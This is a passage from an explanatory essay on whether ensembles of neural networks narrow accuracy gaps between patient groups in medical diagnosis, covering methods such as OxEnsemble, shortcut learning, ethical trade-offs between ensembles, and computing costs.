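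In the age task, the researchers set the thresholds so that the ensemble's selection gap between men and women would roughly match a single network's. The ensemble's accuracy was then 81.8%, slightly higher than before the correction, with a gap of 17.6 points. When they adjusted the thresholds by race, aiming for a gap of 5 points, the ensemble had 81.8% accuracy and a gap of 6.3 points, while single networks had 79.5% accuracy and a gap of 6.1 points. They also tried giving some networks more weight than others, but found no reliable way to choose the weights.

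Thresholds may still remove part of one group's gain from the ensemble, and overall accuracy cannot show whether this has happened. The method also requires the hospital to know each patient's group and to be allowed to use it. According to *OxEnsemble*, the method needs a large set of held-out cases, which small groups rarely have. Thresholds from FairFace often left gaps above the target when applied to UTKFace, whose photographs come from other sources.

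### Scarce data, hard cases and shortcuts

A model can serve a group badly because the group has few cases or because its cases are hard. A 2025 study by Claucich, Hooker and colleagues examines how these two causes interact in ensembles. *OxEnsemble* lists the study among those in which ensembles sometimes helped disadvantaged groups, and follows its suggestion to show a minority's cases more often during training.

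*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) makes a similar distinction for single models. Using data on law students, incomes and crime, it varies the mix of groups in training sets of a fixed size. The paper argues that if changing the mix does not reduce a large gap between groups, something else must be causing the gap, and it suggests that one group's cases are harder to learn.

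How much an ensemble can help depends on the cause of the errors. When there are few training cases, chance differences in training can change a network's predictions, and averaging several networks removes some of the resulting errors. But if minority patients' scans do not show whether they have the disease, adding networks will not help.

Networks can also make the same mistake because they have all learned the same shortcut. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so a network could recognise the background instead of the digit. Hidayat then swapped the backgrounds between digits for the test. With four backgrounds per digit, one network had 37.5% accuracy and an ensemble of eight had 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, which made the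 shortcut harder to learn, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network was already right over 91% of the time, so there was little left to gain.

These images are artificial, but the results on them fit the CelebA results. If most networks have learned to treat short hair or a man's face as a sign of dark hair, they will outvote the few that have not.

### Ensembles built to meet a floor

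An ordinary ensemble helps the worst-served group only if the networks happen to disagree in the right way. *OxEnsemble*, which a 2026 medical imaging conference accepted, instead builds a minimum recall for every group into each member. It works in four steps:

1. A network already trained on other photographs turns each medical image into a list of numbers. All 21 members share this network, which stays fixed.
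2. Each member learns from a different part of the data to predict both the disease and the patient's group.
3. Using cases held out from that member's training, the method combines the two kinds of prediction in the way that gives the highest accuracy while keeping every group's recall above the floor.
4. The 21 members vote.

Most methods that correct a trained model require keeping some cases out of training, and a small group has few to begin with. In this ensemble, the cases held out from one model are used to train others. The method also estimates each patient's group from the image, so the hospital does not need to record it for new patients.

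The guarantee applies the theorem about competent ensembles only to the sick patients in each group. If every member meets the floor and the ensemble is competent for the sick patients in every group, the vote also meets the floor. *OxEnsemble* proves that the ensemble is competent if every member's recall is above 50% in each group and the members err independently.

Members that share a network and much of their data are unlikely to err independently. The paper notes that a high enough minimum recall would still work, since members with perfect recall never miss a disease, but the required minimum may differ from 50%. In its tests on two datasets, the condition failed badly when recall was below 50%, and the failures levelled off above that. The guarantee also does not cover healthy patients, so a hospital still has to check how many false alarms the ensemble makes.

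Members have to exceed the floor by some margin on the held-out cases, because recall may be lower for new patients. For a floor *k*, the paper requires a recall of

*k* + *z* × √[*k*(1 − *k*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)],

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sick patients in the held-out set and in the later test, and *z* depends on how much confidence the hospital wants. For a floor of 80%, 60 sick patients in each set and 95% confidence (*z* = 1.645), the required recall is 92%. With 600 in each set, it is 84%. A small group therefore needs a wider margin, which usually means more false alarms.

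The guarantee is weaker for equal recall. Even if every member has nearly equal recall across groups, voting can help one group more than another. *OxEnsemble* treats this as less troubling than levelling down, because the new gap appears when a group does better than expected.

The paper tested OxEnsemble on two collections of skin images and one of eye images for diagnosing glaucoma. For the skin images, it measured the best accuracy each method could reach at each recall floor from 50% to 100%, then averaged the results. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had 60 positive cases, the average was 67.7% for OxEnsemble, 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single ordinary network. On HAM10000, the other skin collection, OxEnsemble's lead over the ordinary ensemble was much smaller (71.1% against 69.8%). Unlike in Ko and colleagues' tests, larger ensembles were not consistently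 better.

For glaucoma, the aim was equal recall. OxEnsemble reduced the gap in recall from 6% to under 5% and lost less than one point of accuracy compared with an ordinary ensemble. Its accuracy was 66.5%, against 65.7% for a single network corrected in a similar way. An ensemble with separate thresholds for each group had a recall gap of more than 11%.

### Mixing corrected and uncorrected models

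Averaging can also recover some of the accuracy a majority loses when developers correct a model in favour of rare cases. Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, studied models that predict a number, and focused on rare values of that number rather than on a minority group. For their ensembles, they corrected the imbalance by adding examples of rare values to the training data.

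On 42 real datasets, corrections that improved predictions of rare values generally worsened predictions of common ones, and the strongest corrections often worsened them most. The researchers then averaged the predictions of one corrected network and one uncorrected network. For common values, the corrected network did worse than the uncorrected one on most datasets, but the average beat the uncorrected network about as often as it lost to it. For rare values, the average beat the uncorrected network on more datasets than the corrected network did. A plain average worked better than switching between the two networks or weighting them by how rare the predicted value was.

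The results show how often each approach won, not by how much, and common values are not a group of people. The study also compares an average of two networks with a single uncorrected one. Averaging any two networks tends to help, so some of the recovery may not come from mixing corrected and uncorrected models. An average of two uncorrected networks might have predicted common values even better. In that case, the majority would have been no worse off than with a single model, but worse off than with an ordinary ensemble.

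### Accuracy lost and accuracy forgone

Suppose the hospital can now choose between two ensembles of ten networks each. F is an ordinary ensemble, and G has extra training for the minority.

| Model | Accuracy, majority/minority (%) | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total errors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95/75 | 450 | 250 | 700 | 20 |
| F | 97/76 | 270 | 240 | 510 | 21 |
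| G | 95/85 | 450 | 150 | 600 | 10 |

The most obvious drawback of a fairer model is that a group may lose accuracy compared with a single model, but neither ensemble has this drawback here. Moving from A to G prevents 100 errors among minority patients and adds none among majority patients, so majority patients as a group have no grounds to object to G by comparing it with A.

Moving from A to F also harms neither group, but it widens the gap by a point. Utilitarians and prioritarians would approve because both groups gain. Supporters of maximin would too, because the worse-served group's accuracy rises from 75% to 76%. Sufficientarians have no reason to object either. Telic egalitarians must count the wider gap against F, but would prefer A overall only if each point of gap were worse than 190 errors. Conditional egalitarians can accept F without reservation, because keeping A for the sake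 of equality would benefit nobody.

The move would not be a gain for all if people were competing, as applicants for a fixed number of university places are.

Minority patients can still object to F by comparing it with G. This is where the second cost appears, the accuracy that a group forgoes compared with the best ensemble for it. Choosing G over F means 180 more errors in the majority and 90 fewer in the minority, which is a transfer. It needs the same kind of justification as the move from A to B:

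- A utilitarian who counts all errors equally chooses F.
- A prioritarian chooses G if a minority error counts more than twice as much as a majority error. The median weight of 2.6 in the Dutch health survey would be enough.
- Maximin selects G, and so does a floor of 80%. A floor of 76% would allow both, and F makes fewer errors.
- An egalitarian who gives each point of gap a fixed weight chooses G if a point is as bad as more than about eight errors.
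- On Scanlon's approach, a minority patient's 9 points outweigh a majority patient's 2, if we compare their prospects before diagnosis.

Whether the 180 errors count as a loss for majority patients depends on the baseline. Accuracy for these patients stays the same if the hospital switches from A to G, but falls by 2 points if it switches from F to G.

### The cost of computing

Computing costs fall on whoever pays for the model, and on patients who might have benefited from the money. These costs can be very small for ordinary image networks. Schweighofer and colleagues trained each network in about three hours on a graphics processor, so ten networks would cost about $90 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

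Going from five to 21 versions of A in the first example would require 48 more hours, or $144, and prevent about 19 more errors among 10,000 patients. That is about $7 per error, and all of these errors are in the minority. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might stop at five networks because it had barely changed. Even a utilitarian should pay $7 to prevent a misdiagnosis. But if training cost a thousand times as much, each error would cost about $7,400 to prevent, and the money might do more good elsewhere, though prioritarians would be willing to pay more than utilitarians.

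Predictions can also take more computation, because an ordinary ensemble runs every network on every scan. *OxEnsemble* largely avoids this by sharing one network among its members. Training took about 32 minutes instead of under nine, but a prediction took about as long as with a single model.

An ensemble should also be compared with other ways to use the same computing power. In one of Hidayat's tests, a single larger network was 25 points more accurate on the swapped backgrounds than two smaller networks of about the same total size. If the hospital could get the minority's gain from a larger network, the ensemble would not be the best use of its budget.

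### Choosing between F and G

As with A and B, the hospital should first consider using F for majority patients and G for minority patients, if the law and its patients allow it. That would leave only 420 errors in total, though the hospital would have to run both ensembles.

If everyone must have the same model, the hospital should not choose A, because F and G are each better than A for at least one group and worse for neither. Suppose the hospital counts a minority error as 2.6 majority errors. F then has 270 + 2.6 × 240 = 894 weighted errors and G has 450 + 2.6 × 150 = 840, so the hospital should choose G. With a weight of 1.5, F has 630 and G has 675, so it should choose F.

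The kind of error could change this, as it could for B. If all 180 extra majority errors under G were false alarms, and 20 of the 90 minority errors it prevents were missed diseases, each ten times as bad as a false alarm, G would be the better choice even without giving the minority extra weight. If G turned out not to work for new patients, the hospital should use F and not go back to A just because A has a smaller gap.

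To make this decision possible, a developer should report more than the ensemble's average accuracy and the size of its gap:

- accuracy, recall and false positive rate for each group, along with the number of errors of each kind;
- the same results for a single network, an ordinary ensemble with the same number of members, and a larger network that needs similar computing;
- results for several ensemble sizes, since the worst-served group may keep gaining after the average has levelled off;
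- how often the members disagree within each group, and how many cases nearly all of them get wrong;
- the cost of training and of each prediction, and whether the model needs to know a patient's group.

The developer should also report how much the results vary between training runs and how many cases they are based on. In a group with 60 sick patients, correctly identifying one more raises recall by 1.7 points, which is as much as the recall gap grew in the age task.
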